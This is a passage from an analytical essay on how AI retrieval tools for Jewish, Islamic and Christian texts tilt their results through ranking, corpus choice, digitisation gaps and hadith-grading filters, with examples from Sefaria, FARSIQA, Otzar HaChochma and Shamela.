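A defender of surfacing tools can accept all of this and still think them much better than a bot that rules on questions. Such a bot gives every user the same answer, while a tool that shows texts leaves the conclusion to households, study circles and rabbis, who can go on disagreeing. Sefaria promises responses that are "always cited, always linked", so a user can open a passage, see that it concerns a different case and discard it. Selection also existed before these tools, since teachers decide what to teach, shelves hold only some books, and search engines rank their results. A Hanafi teacher may well present only the Hanafi ruling, whereas even the page that is proportional to texts would show a follower of school A four passages from rival schools.

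Leaving the conclusion to the community limits the tool's influence, especially where people discuss the texts with others before they act. But if everyone in a study circle has used the same tool, they may all bring the same ten passages to the discussion and not know what the tool left out.

Checking citations is a weaker safeguard. It can reveal that a passage is fake, misquoted or irrelevant, but not that the selection is lopsided, because every text in a lopsided selection can be authentic and relevant. Readers in the click studies also seldom opened the sources they were shown.

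The comparison with teachers shows that selecting texts is not wrong in itself. It is weaker support for calling a tool neutral, since teachers rarely claim to be neutral. A student usually knows which school the teacher belongs to and can find another teacher. Teachers with different leanings also balance each other to some extent, while a single popular tool repeats the same leaning to everyone. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a range of AI systems with different biases could together provide a kind of neutrality. For religious texts, believers would then have to use several tools, or at least know which way each one leans. An openly Hanafi tool may therefore mislead people less than a general one that never mentions schools.

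### The case against

Critics can point out that a page has limited room. If it shows ten passages, someone or something has to choose and rank them, and users don't see the ones left out. The label "only sources" makes this worse because it suggests that the texts weren't selected. On this view, a tool that surfaces texts has more influence than one that gives rulings, because users who know they are reading a ruling can at least argue with it.

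The builder may answer that nobody adjusted the ranking. Iwasa retells an example that Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children quarrel and ask their father to take sides. He knows that if he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. A builder who leaves a ranking untouched does much the same for the school with the most texts. Raz concluded from the example that neutrality can be unfair, not that the father had abandoned it. A critic who objects to the untouched ranking may be asking for fairness to small schools, and should say so, because the builder could sincerely reply that the tool is neutral.

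A page must have an order, but that order need not favour anyone, so the argument from order is also weaker than it seems. If the program shuffles the ten passages for each search, every passage comes first equally often. However, shuffling may put the passage that answers the question best at the bottom, and it doesn't change how many places each school has.

Showing no texts at all would treat the schools identically. Similarly, Iwasa points out that if citizens prefer different amounts of some good, a state can be almost equally far from what each of them prefers by supplying a thousand times too much, which nobody wants. Fisher and colleagues rate refusing to answer as fair and safe but not useful.

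The strongest objection is to the label "only sources." Everything on the page is a source, but a reader could wrongly take the label to mean that no one chose the texts. A builder can meet this objection by changing the label, and the tool can still surface texts.

### Whether tilt is a matter of degree

Even if a builder can't make a tool perfectly neutral, they might still try to make it more neutral. Raz's readers disagree about whether he thinks this is possible. Iwasa takes him to deny that a state can even approximate neutrality, while Fisher and colleagues quote his remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and base their proposals on it. The two readings are easier to reconcile if degrees of neutrality only make sense relative to a chosen baseline.

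In the example, one can measure a page's distance from a standard by counting the places that would have to be reassigned to meet it. A page with ten passages from A is four places away from being proportional to texts, seven from being proportional to adherents and nearly seven from an equal split. A page with four from A, four from B and two from C is two places from the first standard, one from the second and one and a third from the third. The second page is closer to all three standards, so a critic can call the all-A page more tilted without first deciding which standard is correct.

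The page proportional to texts and the page proportional to adherents each match one standard exactly and miss the other by three places. Measuring them cannot establish which is less tilted, so someone has to decide whether a page should be proportional to texts or to adherents.

Dai and Xiao argue for keeping conflicting measures of fairness side by side, since dropping one drops the moral view behind it. They cite a study of 18 real datasets that found many models that come close to satisfying such measures together, even though no model can do so exactly. A builder could apply this approach by rejecting any page more than two places away from any of the three distributions. The page with four, four and two would pass. The limit of two is arbitrary, but critics can see it and argue for another.

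### Rules within the traditions

Builders can take their standard of neutrality from a religious tradition instead of from political philosophy. Jews and Muslims have worked out, over many centuries, rules for handling disagreement, and those rules rarely give all recorded opinions equal weight.

The tractate Eduyot in the Mishnah (1:5) explains why a single sage's opinion is recorded even though the law follows the majority. A later court may prefer that opinion and rely on it. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5* calls this answer slightly cryptic and offers one reading among several. A later court can normally overturn an earlier one only if it is greater in both wisdom and number, but on this reading a recorded minority opinion gives it another way.

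Rabbi Judah gives the opposite reason in the next paragraph. He says the Mishnah records the lone opinion so that when someone claims to have received it as tradition, others can tell him it was rejected. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6* notes the irony that the dispute about preserving minority opinions itself preserves one. Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* calls the Mishnah an "open" work on the first account and a "closed" one on Rabbi Judah's.

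Both accounts require that the minority opinion appear and that the reader know it is a minority opinion. A later judge needs to know this to revive the opinion, and Rabbi Judah wants people to know it so that they don't follow the opinion. None of the five standards mentions labeling minority opinions. Equal exposure without labels would satisfy neither side in Eduyot, because the reader could mistake one sage's dissent for half of the tradition.

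The number of people a person hears a view from can even change what he ought to do. The same tractate tells of Akavia ben Mehalalel, who held to an opinion because he had received it from a majority, but told his son to give it up because the son had heard it only from him. By that reasoning, a tool that shows four authorities for one view and one for another gives its user apparent evidence of which view the majority holds, whether or not its builder intended that.

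The Talmud also has a rule for someone facing two sages who disagree, which Finegold (2025) quotes from tractate Avodah Zarah in *Should You Pose Your Questions About Judaism to AI?* The person should follow the sage who is greater in wisdom and has the majority with him, or the stricter one if neither stands out. The Talmud then adds Rabbi Joshua ben Korha's refinement, that one follows the stricter view on laws from the Torah and the more lenient view on laws the rabbis made. Suppose a tool shows one permission and one prohibition on a Torah law, but leaves out their authors' standing. A reader who applies the rule would choose the prohibition, so giving both rulings equal exposure would push careful readers towards strictness.

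Muslim jurists call disagreement ikhtilaf. According to a hadith, a judge who reasons his way to the right answer earns two rewards, and one who makes an honest mistake earns one. A common maxim forbids condemning others on questions where qualified scholars differ, though jurists dispute which questions those are. So scholars in this tradition are expected to respect several opinions and still look for the strongest.

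Preferring one proof or opinion over another is called tarjih, and the schools disagree about how to do it. When two texts conflict, most legal theorists try to reconcile them before preferring one. Hanafi theorists usually reconcile them only if they cannot show that one text replaced the other or is stronger. Hanafi books tell of a debate between Abu Hanifa and the Syrian jurist al-Awza'i about raising the hands during prayer. Al-Awza'i preferred his hadith because its chain of transmitters was shorter. Abu Hanifa preferred his own because its transmitters understood the law better. A program that lists hadith with shorter chains first applies one rule to every text, but that rule places al-Awza'i's hadith above Abu Hanifa's.

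Each school also has rules for choosing among its own opinions, such as the Hanafi rules on when a mufti follows Abu Hanifa and when he follows Abu Hanifa's students. Someone who asks what the school teaches usually wants the opinion those rules select. Many jurists also forbid lay Muslims to collect the most lenient ruling from every school, and a page that lists all the schools together makes this easier.

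### What an argument needs from its sources

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of tradition can help explain these rules. In *After Virtue* (1981) he described a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about what the tradition is for. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he added that a tradition develops as its members restate their basic agreements in answer to outside critics and through their own disputes over interpretation.

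If that is right, believers need more from their sources than a fair number of passages for each side. A page could match any of the distributions in the table exactly and still contain ten unconnected rulings. Believers need to see the reasons behind a ruling and who was replying to whom. They may learn less from six passages in which A repeats one ruling than from a single passage by A, B's objection to it and A's reply. They also need the arguments that lost, since later members may return to them, and some sign of what the community accepts now.

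MacIntyre also denied that anyone can judge between traditions from a standpoint outside all of them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* makes the related point that a principle of neutrality cannot be neutral about all values if it rests on values such as equality or autonomy. Even wanting to present a tradition as an argument can mean taking a side within it. Sefaria says its assistant invites the learning that Jewish tradition values, including "probing multiple viewpoints". That fits the view of the sages who wanted minority opinions kept available for later courts. Rabbi Judah also wanted people to see those opinions, but as ones the majority had rejected, so a tool that omits the rejection does not present them as he wanted.

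## Deciding which texts the tool can search

A tool can show a reader a minority opinion only if somebody has put it into the corpus. Builders decide the canon, meaning which texts count as authoritative for the tool's users. They also decide, or inherit from whoever typed and scanned the books, the coverage, meaning how much of that canon a program can search. A Catholic whose Bible app lacks 2 Maccabees is affected by a decision about the canon, while someone whose rabbi's written replies survive only as blurred scans is affected by poor coverage. In both cases a text is missing and the tool doesn't mark the gap.

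### Where the canon ends

Sunni Muslims give special standing to six hadith collections and rank those of al-Bukhari and Muslim highest. Twelver Shia Muslims, the largest Shia group, have four collections of their own. These also record sayings of the imams, members of the Prophet's family whom Twelvers regard as his rightful successors. So the two communities differ over whose words can count as hadith, as well as which reports to believe.

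Suppose a couple ask whether they may marry for a fixed term. Sunnis and Twelver Shia agree that the Prophet once allowed this. Muslim's collection has reports that he later forbade it until the Day of Resurrection, while *al-Kafi*, the best known of the four Shia books, has reports in which the imams treat it as lawful. Without giving a ruling, a tool that searches only the six Sunni books will surface a ban, and one that searches only the four Shia books will mostly surface permission.

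Putting both sets into one corpus helps, but each set contains some reports that support the other side. Shia writers often cite a Companion's recollection, found in Muslim's Sunni collection, that people went on contracting temporary marriages until the caliph Umar stopped them. One of the four Shia books, al-Tusi's *Tahdhib al-ahkam*, has a report that the Prophet forbade the practice at the battle of Khaybar. Al-Tusi's explanation is that this was said under threat from opponents and is not the real teaching. A tool that gives the report without his explanation would show a Twelver a ban that Twelver law rejects.

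For Christians, a comparable question is whether to pray for the dead. Most Protestant Bibles have 66 books and Catholic Bibles have 73. The clearest support for the practice is in 2 Maccabees, one of the seven extra books. In it, Judas Maccabeus pays for a sacrifice on behalf of soldiers who died wearing pagan amulets, and the author praises him for it.

The Ethiopian Orthodox Church also prays for its dead. Its Bible is usually counted as 81 books, including Enoch and Jubilees. But most lists of its canon have three books called Meqabyan instead of the Catholic books of Maccabees, and they tell different stories despite the similar name. A builder who treated the Ethiopian Bible as the Catholic one plus eight books would give Ethiopian readers a proof text from Maccabees, which is outside their scripture.

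A collection can include a book without treating it as equal to the rest. The Church of England's Thirty-nine Articles allow people to read 2 Maccabees and similar books for moral instruction, but not to establish doctrine, and the King James Bible of 1611 printed them in a separate section. A tool can mark a similar distinction with a label. The label has to stay attached when the program splits the book into passages, or the reader will see a verse with no sign of which section it came from.

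Buddhist canons differ on whether a monk may eat meat. The Pali canon, which Theravada Buddhists follow, allows it unless the monk has seen, heard or suspected that someone killed the animal for him. In one episode the Buddha refuses a request to ban meat and fish altogether. The Chinese and Tibetan canons include monastic rules with the same permission, but also Mahayana scriptures such as the Lankavatara Sutra, which condemns meat-eating at length. A tool that searches only the Pali texts can't return a general ban, however it ranks its results. If it searches either of the other canons, the ranking may determine which view comes first.

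Yet Chinese monks and nuns are normally vegetarian and many Tibetan ones eat meat, although both canons contain the Lankavatara. Their teachers and monasteries have evidently settled the matter in ways that a reader couldn't learn from the list of scriptures. Which texts the tool can search probably matters more to someone who reads the results alone, without a teacher.

### The 23 websites behind FARSIQA

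A tool's name is a poor guide to which religious texts it searches. *FARSIQA* (Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about Islam in Persian, for a community it puts at over 100 million Persian-speaking Muslims. Most Iranians are Twelver Shia, but most Muslims in Afghanistan and Tajikistan follow the Sunni Hanafi school.

The system searches text from 23 websites. Eleven are encyclopedias, with about 431,000 articles, and twelve are question-and-answer platforms, with about 304,000 answers. That makes about 735,000 documents, though the total in the paper's abstract is over a million. The system splits the documents into 1.7 million passages, which may explain the larger figure. One digital library in Qom, the centre of Shia learning in Iran, supplies 250,000 of the documents, or about a third.

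None of the 23 sources is a hadith collection, so the system does not directly index the six Sunni books or the four Shia ones. It mostly searches what later writers have said about such texts. Some hadith will still appear because encyclopedia articles quote them, but only those the article writers chose to quote. Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli name classical hadith collections as sources to add.

They also write that they gathered the sources to ensure diversity across Islamic perspectives. In their discussion of limitations, however, they acknowledge that the corpus is predominantly Shia and that answers may reflect this. One of their own prompts shows how that could happen. The prompt is meant to make the model discard unhelpful passages, and its example is a user who asks whether Islam permits horse meat and what religious authorities say about its being disliked. The sample passage states that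 horse meat is lawful but disliked in Shia law, and it names two ayatollahs. In the prompt, this counts as a direct answer to both parts of the question.

Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists permit horse meat without disapproval, citing a hadith in al-Bukhari's collection that the Prophet allowed it. Abu Hanifa disliked it, but his two leading students did not. A user who asked about Islam would therefore get only one community's position. The filter can't detect this, because it removes only irrelevant passages, and a passage stating that position is relevant.

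FARSIQA also lists the facts an answer needs, checks whether the retrieved passages supply them, and searches again if they don't. When Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli studied 122 poor answers, they attributed 27.9% of them to retrieval, mostly because the corpus lacked the information. They could detect those gaps because each test question had a known answer. A missing school of law is harder to detect because the tool still answers the horse meat question, finds a source for every fact on its list, and stops searching.

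The system refused 97 of 100 unanswerable questions from outside its field, such as what the flag of Japan means. But it is instructed to treat any question about an Islamic person, book or concept as within its field, so it will accept a question about Shafi'i law even if it has little Shafi'i law to search. The corpus may be a reasonable choice for an Iranian Twelver, but it is a poor basis for telling a Tajik what Islam permits.

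### One database in two editions

The company behind Otzar HaChochma, a database of scanned Hebrew books, sells editions with different selections of books. According to its price list, *Summer Sale* (January 2026), the general edition has 143,000 books and costs $2,265, while the Bnei Torah edition, for yeshiva students and graduates, has 134,000 and costs $2,045. The company says the Bnei Torah edition is identical except that it leaves out certain books "whose world outlook did not correspond to that of the Hareidi sector" (the strictly Orthodox communities).

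The totals differ by 9,000, but the company puts the number of missing books at 6,100. The Jewish Press (2013) printed an older price list with a similar discrepancy. Its totals were 47,350 and 45,150, a difference of 2,200, but the smaller edition was described as having 1,200 fewer books. The company may update its figures at different times, or some books may be missing for other reasons, such as licences, but a buyer cannot tell from the price list.

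Whichever figure is right, the cut is small, between 4% and 6% of the general edition, but it is uneven. Buyers can add packages from particular publishers, including Mosad Harav Kook, which is named after Abraham Isaac Kook, a chief rabbi in Palestine under British rule and a leading thinker of religious Zionism. That package has 1,250 books for owners of the general edition and 929, about a quarter fewer, for owners of the Bnei Torah edition.

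Removing a small share of the texts can matter a great deal on a question where their authors all lean the same way. The sabbatical year may be such a question. The Torah tells farmers in the Land of Israel to let their fields rest every seventh year. Since the late nineteenth century, some rabbis have allowed Jewish farmers to sell their land to a non-Jew for that year so that work can continue. Kook defended the sale in a book on the sabbatical laws. Israel's Chief Rabbinate still arranges such sales, but most Haredi authorities reject them, so a shopper may want to know whether to buy vegetables grown on the sold land.

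It is not certain that the Bnei Torah edition lacks Kook's book. The company does not seem to publish a list of what it removed. The most specific claim comes from Sholom D, an anonymous participant in *Otzar HaCochma vs. HebrewBooks vs. Bar-Ilan* (2021), a forum thread started by a user called ujm. He wrote that the edition leaves out Kook's works on the sabbatical year, even though Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a twentieth-century authority whom Haredi Jews revere, quoted them on nearly every page of his own work on the subject. The claim fits the company's description of the edition and the drop in the Mosad Harav Kook package, but it is one person's word, and the edition may have changed since then.

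Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 books in the general edition discuss the sale, 40 against it and 20 for it, and that 15 of the 20 are by authors the smaller edition excludes. Removing those 15 takes away about 0.01% of the database, but it cuts the share of books on the question that support the sale from a third to a ninth. If a tool drew one passage from each of ten of these books, chosen at random, the chance that none of the ten supported the sale would rise from about 1% to about 27%.

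Readers would still find some of the excluded side's arguments, because opponents quote what they reject. If Sholom D is right, a reader of Auerbach would come across Kook constantly, but only in extracts that someone else chose. A tool that follows citations would find references to Kook but would not have his books to search.

When Sholom D called the edition censored, ujm replied that anyone who wanted the missing books could buy the other edition. That is a fair answer for buyers, because the company labels the product, gives the reason for the removals and charges less for it, and many Haredi buyers presumably want this edition. The answer is weaker for someone who uses a chatbot that a third party has built on the database, because that person never saw the two editions listed for sale.

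The Seforim Blog's *The censorship of Rav Kook and other Hebrew books* lists books that the free library HebrewBooks scanned, put online and later took down without notice or explanation. They include works by the eighteenth-century philosopher Moses Mendelssohn and a 1737 prayer book of the Karaites, Jews who reject the authority of the Talmud. The blog also reports that a periodical from 1844 disappeared from Otzar's general edition, so even the fuller edition does not include everything the company has scanned.

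According to the same post, the first edition of *Pardes Yosef*, a commentary on the Torah, included a letter of approval by Kook, but some later printings have a blank page in its place. If a catalogue gave only the title, a builder could not tell which version had gone into the corpus.

But a book may be missing even if no one objected to it. A commenter on the post insisted that HebrewBooks would gladly host Mosad Harav Kook's books if the publisher gave permission.

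### Books that people can read and programs cannot search

The main obstacle to including recent books is getting permission. Otzar sells a package of 75 books by Ovadia Yosef, a former Sephardi chief rabbi of Israel and perhaps the most influential Sephardi authority of his time. At the copyright holders' request, buyers may not print sections of these books or convert them to text. The same restriction applies to 1,230 books from the publisher Oz Vehadar.

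This condition matters little to someone who reads Yosef's rulings on the screen, but it deprives a builder of the whole collection, because a RAG system can't search pictures of pages. A builder who worked from the Bnei Torah edition and respected the condition would therefore have no text from Yosef, who also supported the sabbatical sale, and perhaps none from Kook either. The builder could ask the copyright holders for a separate licence, but would first have to realise they needed one.

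Licensing texts can be expensive. Foer (2023), in *From Founding to Future*, writes that Sefaria, which he co-founded, had paid publishers millions of dollars to make existing translations free online. Builders with less money depend on works old enough to be out of copyright, so their tools may search plenty of medieval rulings on lamps and ovens but very little by the rabbis or muftis who have written about electricity or fertility treatment.

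Scanning causes a different kind of gap, because optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a picture of a page into text, makes more mistakes with worn type, unusual fonts and handwriting. Some pairs of Hebrew letters differ only by a tiny stroke. If the software misreads one letter in *halav*, the word for milk, it gets *ha-lev*, "the heart". A keyword search for dairy rules will then miss that line. Semantic search may miss it too, since the embedding now partly reflects a sentence about hearts. Errors like this are most common in the texts of communities whose books exist only in old or cheap printings.

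Even accurate text recognition can leave a page in the wrong order. A traditional page of Talmud surrounds the main text with several commentaries. In the forum thread that ujm started, a user who owned both Otzar and the Bar-Ilan database complained that searching Otzar for one medieval commentator also returned everything else on the page. Bar-Ilan stores each commentary as a separate text, so he could search that commentator alone. A program that cuts passages from a page where the texts run together may attribute a commentator's view to the Talmud.

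Language also limits which texts a tool finds. The World Federation's *Preserving the Shia Textual Heritage in the Digital Age*, a position paper from a Shia organisation, notes that Shia scholars have written in Arabic, Persian, English, Urdu and Gujarati, among other languages. Someone researching a question in this literature must search four or five platforms in three languages and compare the results by hand. A tool for English speakers can translate the query, and some embedding models match texts across languages. But these models tend to work better for languages with a lot of text online, so a Gujarati commentary could be in the corpus and still rarely appear in the results.

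### What one library passes on to the next

Digitising a book properly takes a long time. According to Foer, Sefaria spent a year turning a printed edition of the Shulchan Aruch and its commentaries into data a program could use. He points out that this work only has to be done once, and because Sefaria lets anyone reuse its texts, other Jewish sites have already done so. This saves them labour, but they also start with the same gaps as Sefaria.

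The best-documented example is the Arabic program Al-Maktaba al-Shamela, or Shamela, which is free and has thousands of Islamic texts and millions of users. *Bias in the OpenITI corpus*, from KITAB, an Arabic-text research project connected with the Aga Khan University, examines how the collection came about. An Egyptian programmer who went by the name Nafi' began Shamela around 2003 so that he could search all his digital books at once.

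By 2005, members of a forum for Sunni hadith scholars were sharing the program Nafi' had developed, which contained 969 books. Al-Turath, a company that sold digital texts, accused him of theft, and he promised a new version without any books from commercial products. According to KITAB's history of the program, he released it in January 2006 with about 1,800 books from free websites and forums. The dispute influenced which texts millions of people would later search. It also made the texts harder to verify, because the page numbers of most books no longer matched any printed edition and the new version lacked the feature that identified hadith transmitters.

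Nafi' and his colleagues had views about which texts belonged in the collection. An early notice on the website forbade people to use the program to publish anything that strayed from the Sunni path. It allowed users to load books by "the people of innovations", a hostile term for non-Sunni Muslims, but only to refute them. The first collection had almost no poetry. Most of its categories were subjects, but two, and later four, were named after heroes of the Salafi movement, which wants to return to the Islam of the earliest generations. In 2012 a Saudi missionary centre became the sponsor, and the data-entry staff grew from five to thirty.

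Shamela did not leave out other Muslims entirely. Four websites supplied over 90% of the texts in an early version, and one of them was Shia. Users could also import their own books. Zaydi and Ibadi groups, from two smaller branches of Islam, produced separate versions of Shamela with books that the main collection lacked. But the standard download includes neither the books users imported nor the ones these groups added.

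OpenITI, a research corpus of texts from the Islamic world that three academics founded in 2016, got about 45% of its texts from Shamela. Its team started with large free collections because one conversion program could bring in thousands of texts. In the 2021 release, 4,290 of 5,104 works came from Shamela, al-Turath's commercial library or the Shia Online Library.

Fewer than 10% of the works were in all three collections. Of the books in the Shia Online Library, 56% were in neither of the others, so OpenITI would have lost most of that library's books without it. All three collections also omit the large literature in Arabic by and for non-Muslims, according to KITAB's *Diversifying the OpenITI corpus, One Text at a Time*. OpenITI's builders look for such gaps and try to digitise what is missing. KITAB's *Post 1* reports that the corpus has since grown to more than 11,000 works, so the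 2021 proportions may no longer hold.

Many Shia texts have been digitised. Schmidtke's *The Written Heritage of the Muslim World* gives counts of about 7,000 books for Shamela, 4,715 for the Shia Online Library and 35,169 for the Noor Digital Library, an Iranian platform. The Aga Khan Library's *Ahl al-Bayt Library online* describes another database, mainly of Arabic and Persian religious works, with around 18,000 volumes. The libraries count in different units and their contents overlap, so adding the figures would mean little.

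The World Federation's paper attributes the Sunni lean to fragmentation, since Shia libraries are scattered while anyone can search Shamela as a whole. The organisation has a reason to stress this problem because it is promoting its own platform of 14,075 books as the remedy, but its explanation is plausible. A builder in a hurry will use the collection that is free and easy to download, so the lean will come more from convenience than from doctrine.

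Convenience has also shaped research on hadith software. Haque and Islam (2026), in *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models*, find that the field's strongest tests still rely on the six Sunni books, or some of them, because those books are well edited, widely digitised and regular in structure. The neglected material includes collections organised by narrator, short single-topic booklets, regional and sectarian works, and many texts garbled by OCR. A dataset of 650,000 narrations from 926 books showed that much of this literature lacks the regular structure that earlier programs relied on. A developer who tests only on al-Bukhari could therefore badly misjudge how well the program handles an obscure collection.

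The second gap Haque and Islam find is in commentary, where scholars explain a report, reconcile it with others and limit its legal force. They argue that a system which returns a lone hadith without commentary, variants or legal context is not yet a serious aid to jurisprudence. Their review covers only a selection of research papers, so it doesn't measure what commercial apps contain. Ansari, for example, searches a legal encyclopedia as well as hadith. But developers often start from published datasets, where commentary is scarcest.

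Sefaria (2022) states publicly in its collection policy that it places special emphasis on texts with "broad usability and connectivity to other texts." There is a good case for this, since a learner who opens the Talmud gains more from a commentary on that page than from an isolated treatise, and money spent on a widely needed text helps more people.

Under this policy, a text that many others cite is more likely to get into the library. It is then also more likely to appear in an answer, because Sefaria's assistant finds passages partly by following links. A lone dissenter whom later writers ignored has few links, which may be why someone would need a search engine to find him. Texts from communities outside the main network also score poorly on connectivity, however important they were to the people who used them. Ethiopian Jews, for example, preserved their scriptures and prayers in Ge'ez,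 without the Talmud. The policy allows such texts into the library but gives them a weaker claim on the budget.

Foer accepts that no collection will satisfy every Jew. After Sefaria added a translation of the Prophets that avoids gendered pronouns for God, some critics called for a boycott, and others objected to Sefaria including any non-Orthodox works. He replied that Jews have never agreed on "what books belong on the shelf", and that Sefaria makes books available and lets users choose among them. This is a strong defence of a library, where readers can ignore a book, but a weaker one of a chatbot that picks the passages itself. The chatbot might quote a Reform commentary to an Orthodox user who would never open one, or omit it and leave a Reform user unaware that it exists.

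### Broad and narrow collections

One argument for including as many texts as possible is that a broad corpus is less likely to leave out a position altogether. The World Federation plans to add the main Sunni collections to its Shia platform because, it says, serious Shia scholars have never worked in isolation from the rest of Islam.

A larger collection doesn't necessarily cover a wider range of views. Participants in the forum thread put the Bar-Ilan database at about 2,000 books and Otzar at over 100,000. Ujm argued that Otzar could hardly be the censored one, since the others lacked tens of thousands of its books. Sholom D replied that Bar-Ilan includes religious Zionist authorities whom the Bnei Torah edition leaves out. If he is right, Bar-Ilan covers more of the dispute over the sabbatical year, despite being far smaller.

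Adding books can also make a small school harder to find. In the earlier example, a random page of ten left out school C, with its 10 passages in 100, about one time in three. If the builder digitises another 300 passages, all from A and B, a random page will leave C out more than three times in four, even though none of C's passages have been removed. A tool that ranks by relevance doesn't choose at random, but it still has to fill the same ten places from many more passages.

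A narrow corpus has the advantage that people can check it. A panel of scholars could read the passages from six hadith collections over some years, but nobody will read 143,000 books. Some builders narrow the corpus further by leaving out hadith that scholars have graded as weak. The main danger is giving the tool a name that suggests it covers more than it does. If it is called "Search the six Sunni collections", a Shia user knows at once to look elsewhere, but calling the same tool "Ask Islam" misleads everyone who doesn't already know which texts are missing.

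For a tool with a mixed audience, a broad corpus with community labels on each text seems the better choice, since the program can then search each community's books separately and show which is which. For a tool that serves one congregation or school, a narrow corpus is easier to defend. In both cases the number of books says little, and a more useful measure is coverage by position:

coverage of a position = searchable works that argue for it ÷ all known works that argue for it

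In the invented example of the sabbatical sale, the smaller edition has 5 of the 20 books in favour and all 40 of the books against. Coverage is therefore 25% for one side and 100% for the other, although the smaller edition leaves out almost nothing from the database as a whole. A search can count the works the edition includes, but someone who knows the literature has to list the works that ought to be there, including those nobody has scanned. Scholars from different camps may well produce different lists.

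A builder could list twenty or thirty disputes that every teacher in the tradition knows, along with the main works on each side, and then search word for word for a distinctive sentence from each work. If the sentence doesn't come up, the work is missing or the scan has garbled it. If the sentence comes up but the work never appears when someone asks about the dispute in ordinary language, the tool has the work but ranks it too low.

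## Grading texts as authentic or weak

An AI tool may leave out a hadith that is in its corpus and matches the question well because its builder told it to exclude weak reports. This filter relies on grades, each of which is one scholar's judgement, and competent scholars who use much the same method often disagree about the same report. Excluding weak reports can still seem like a modest precaution, because hardly any Muslim wants to read words falsely attributed to the Prophet and a program can easily read a grade.

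### What a grader checks

A hadith has a text (matn) and a chain of the people who passed it on (isnad). The chain runs from the collector who wrote the report down, often in the ninth century, back through teachers and their teachers to a Companion, a Muslim who had known the Prophet. Under the classical Sunni definition, a report is sahih (sound) if it meets five conditions:

- Each transmitter received it directly from the one before. Graders compare dates of death, home towns and journeys to see whether two people could have met.
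- Each transmitter was an upright Muslim.
- Each transmitter was accurate, whether from memory or from notes. Critics tested this by comparing a man's versions with those of his teacher's other students.
- It does not contradict what more reliable transmitters related.
- It has no hidden defect, such as a Companion's own remark that someone later took for the Prophet's. The chain may look perfect, so a grader can find the error only by collecting every version.

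If a transmitter was honest but somewhat less accurate, the report is hasan (good). Jurists base rulings on both kinds, so the most important boundary for a filter is between hasan and da'if (weak). Weakness also has degrees. According to Ulum al-Hadith's *The Usage of Weak Narrations*, a report is mildly weak if its only problem is that a reliable transmitter occasionally misremembered. A report is weaker if nobody has established a transmitter's good character, and weaker still if the chain has gaps. Mawdu' (fabricated) reports are the lowest grade.

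Scholars can upgrade a mildly weak report to hasan ("good") if it also reached collectors through other chains of transmission, but they can't upgrade a report that depends on a known liar.

### Where competent graders disagree

Graders learn about transmitters from biographical dictionaries, which record the conflicting opinions of earlier critics. Some critics praised Sulayman al-Shadhkuni, a ninth-century transmitter, for his memory and his knowledge of other transmitters. Others accused him of making up hadith, and most judged him unreliable. When the critics are more evenly divided, a modern grader has to decide whose opinion to trust.

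Graders also disagree about gaps in a report's chain of transmission. In a mursal report, as the term is usually used, a Muslim of the generation after the Companions quotes the Prophet without naming his source. Hanafi and Maliki jurists have often accepted such reports from trustworthy people. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of another Sunni school, wanted supporting evidence, and most hadith specialists class mursal reports as weak. Other gaps are only suspected. Some trustworthy men practiced tadlis, passing on a report "from" a teacher they had met when they had heard it through someone else. A strict grader rejects a report that such a man passes on with the word "from", unless he says elsewhere that he heard it directly from the teacher. A lenient grader may accept it if the man rarely concealed a source.

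Some Hanafi scholars also grade a hadith by who relied on it, independently of its surviving chain of transmission. If a leading jurist such as Abu Hanifa based a ruling on it, they count that as evidence that he considered it sound. A grader who accepts this criterion will tend to find that the school's rulings rest on sound hadith.

Corroboration causes many of the disagreements between modern graders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader at first thinks it equally likely that the Prophet did or did not say something, and that one weak chain makes it three times as likely that he did:

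odds after two independent chains = 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 to 1

One chain gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and two independent chains give 90%. But if the second chain is a copy of the first, the figure stays at 75%. Hadith scholars do ask whether the chains are independent, though they don't calculate odds like this.

Twelver Shia chains can end with an imam as well as with the Prophet. Twelver graders also judge the Companions individually, whereas Sunnis hold that all the Companions were upright. Software can apply the Sunni doctrine as a rule. Parallel Quran, a website that also carries hadith, gives every Companion its highest rating for a transmitter and has an audit tool to find and correct any lower ratings in its data. A Twelver would see some of those corrections as mistakes.

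Since about the thirteenth century, Twelver scholars have commonly used four grades. A report is sahih if every transmitter was a trustworthy Twelver. It is hasan if they were all Twelvers but earlier authorities praised some of them without calling them trustworthy. It is muwaththaq (reliable) if some were trustworthy but belonged to another group. Any other report is weak. Many Twelver jurists base rulings on muwaththaq reports, but a filter written for Sunni grades might drop them because it doesn't recognise the word.

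A "sound only" filter would also remove much more from the Shia books than their users expect. By an often repeated traditional count, 5,072 of the roughly 16,000 reports in *al-Kafi* are sound and 9,485 are weak. Some Twelvers, the Akhbaris, rejected the four grades and relied on the early collections as they stood. Other Twelvers accept a weak report if the early jurists acted on it.

### How al-Albani's verdicts became the default

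Users of English hadith websites probably see the name of Muhammad Nasir al-Din al-Albani (1914–1999) beside a grade more often than any other. *Muḥammad Nāṣir al-Dīn al-Albānī* (Hamdeh, 2019) describes him as one of the most influential Salafi hadith scholars of the twentieth century. He moved from Albania to Damascus as a child. His father became a leading Hanafi scholar among the Albanians there, but al-Albani rejected loyalty to the Hanafi school and wanted Muslims to follow the Qur'an and the Prophet's example directly. He was largely self-taught and wrote 217 books.

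Many of those books are older collections with the weak reports taken out. He divided each of the four Sunan, the collections of Abu Dawud, al-Tirmidhi, al-Nasa'i and Ibn Majah, into sound and weak volumes. The four Sunan and the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim make up the six Sunni books. An education office of the Gulf states began publishing the sound volumes in the late 1980s, so a reader could own "the sound Abu Dawud" and never see the rest of Abu Dawud's book. Software with a "sound only" filter hides the weak reports in the same way.

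Abu Dawud did not divide his book this way. In a letter to the scholars of Mecca, he explained that he pointed out serious weakness where he found it. He also said that a mursal report could serve as evidence if no report with a complete chain contradicted it, though it was not as strong. So a modern grader's weak volume includes some reports that Abu Dawud thought usable.

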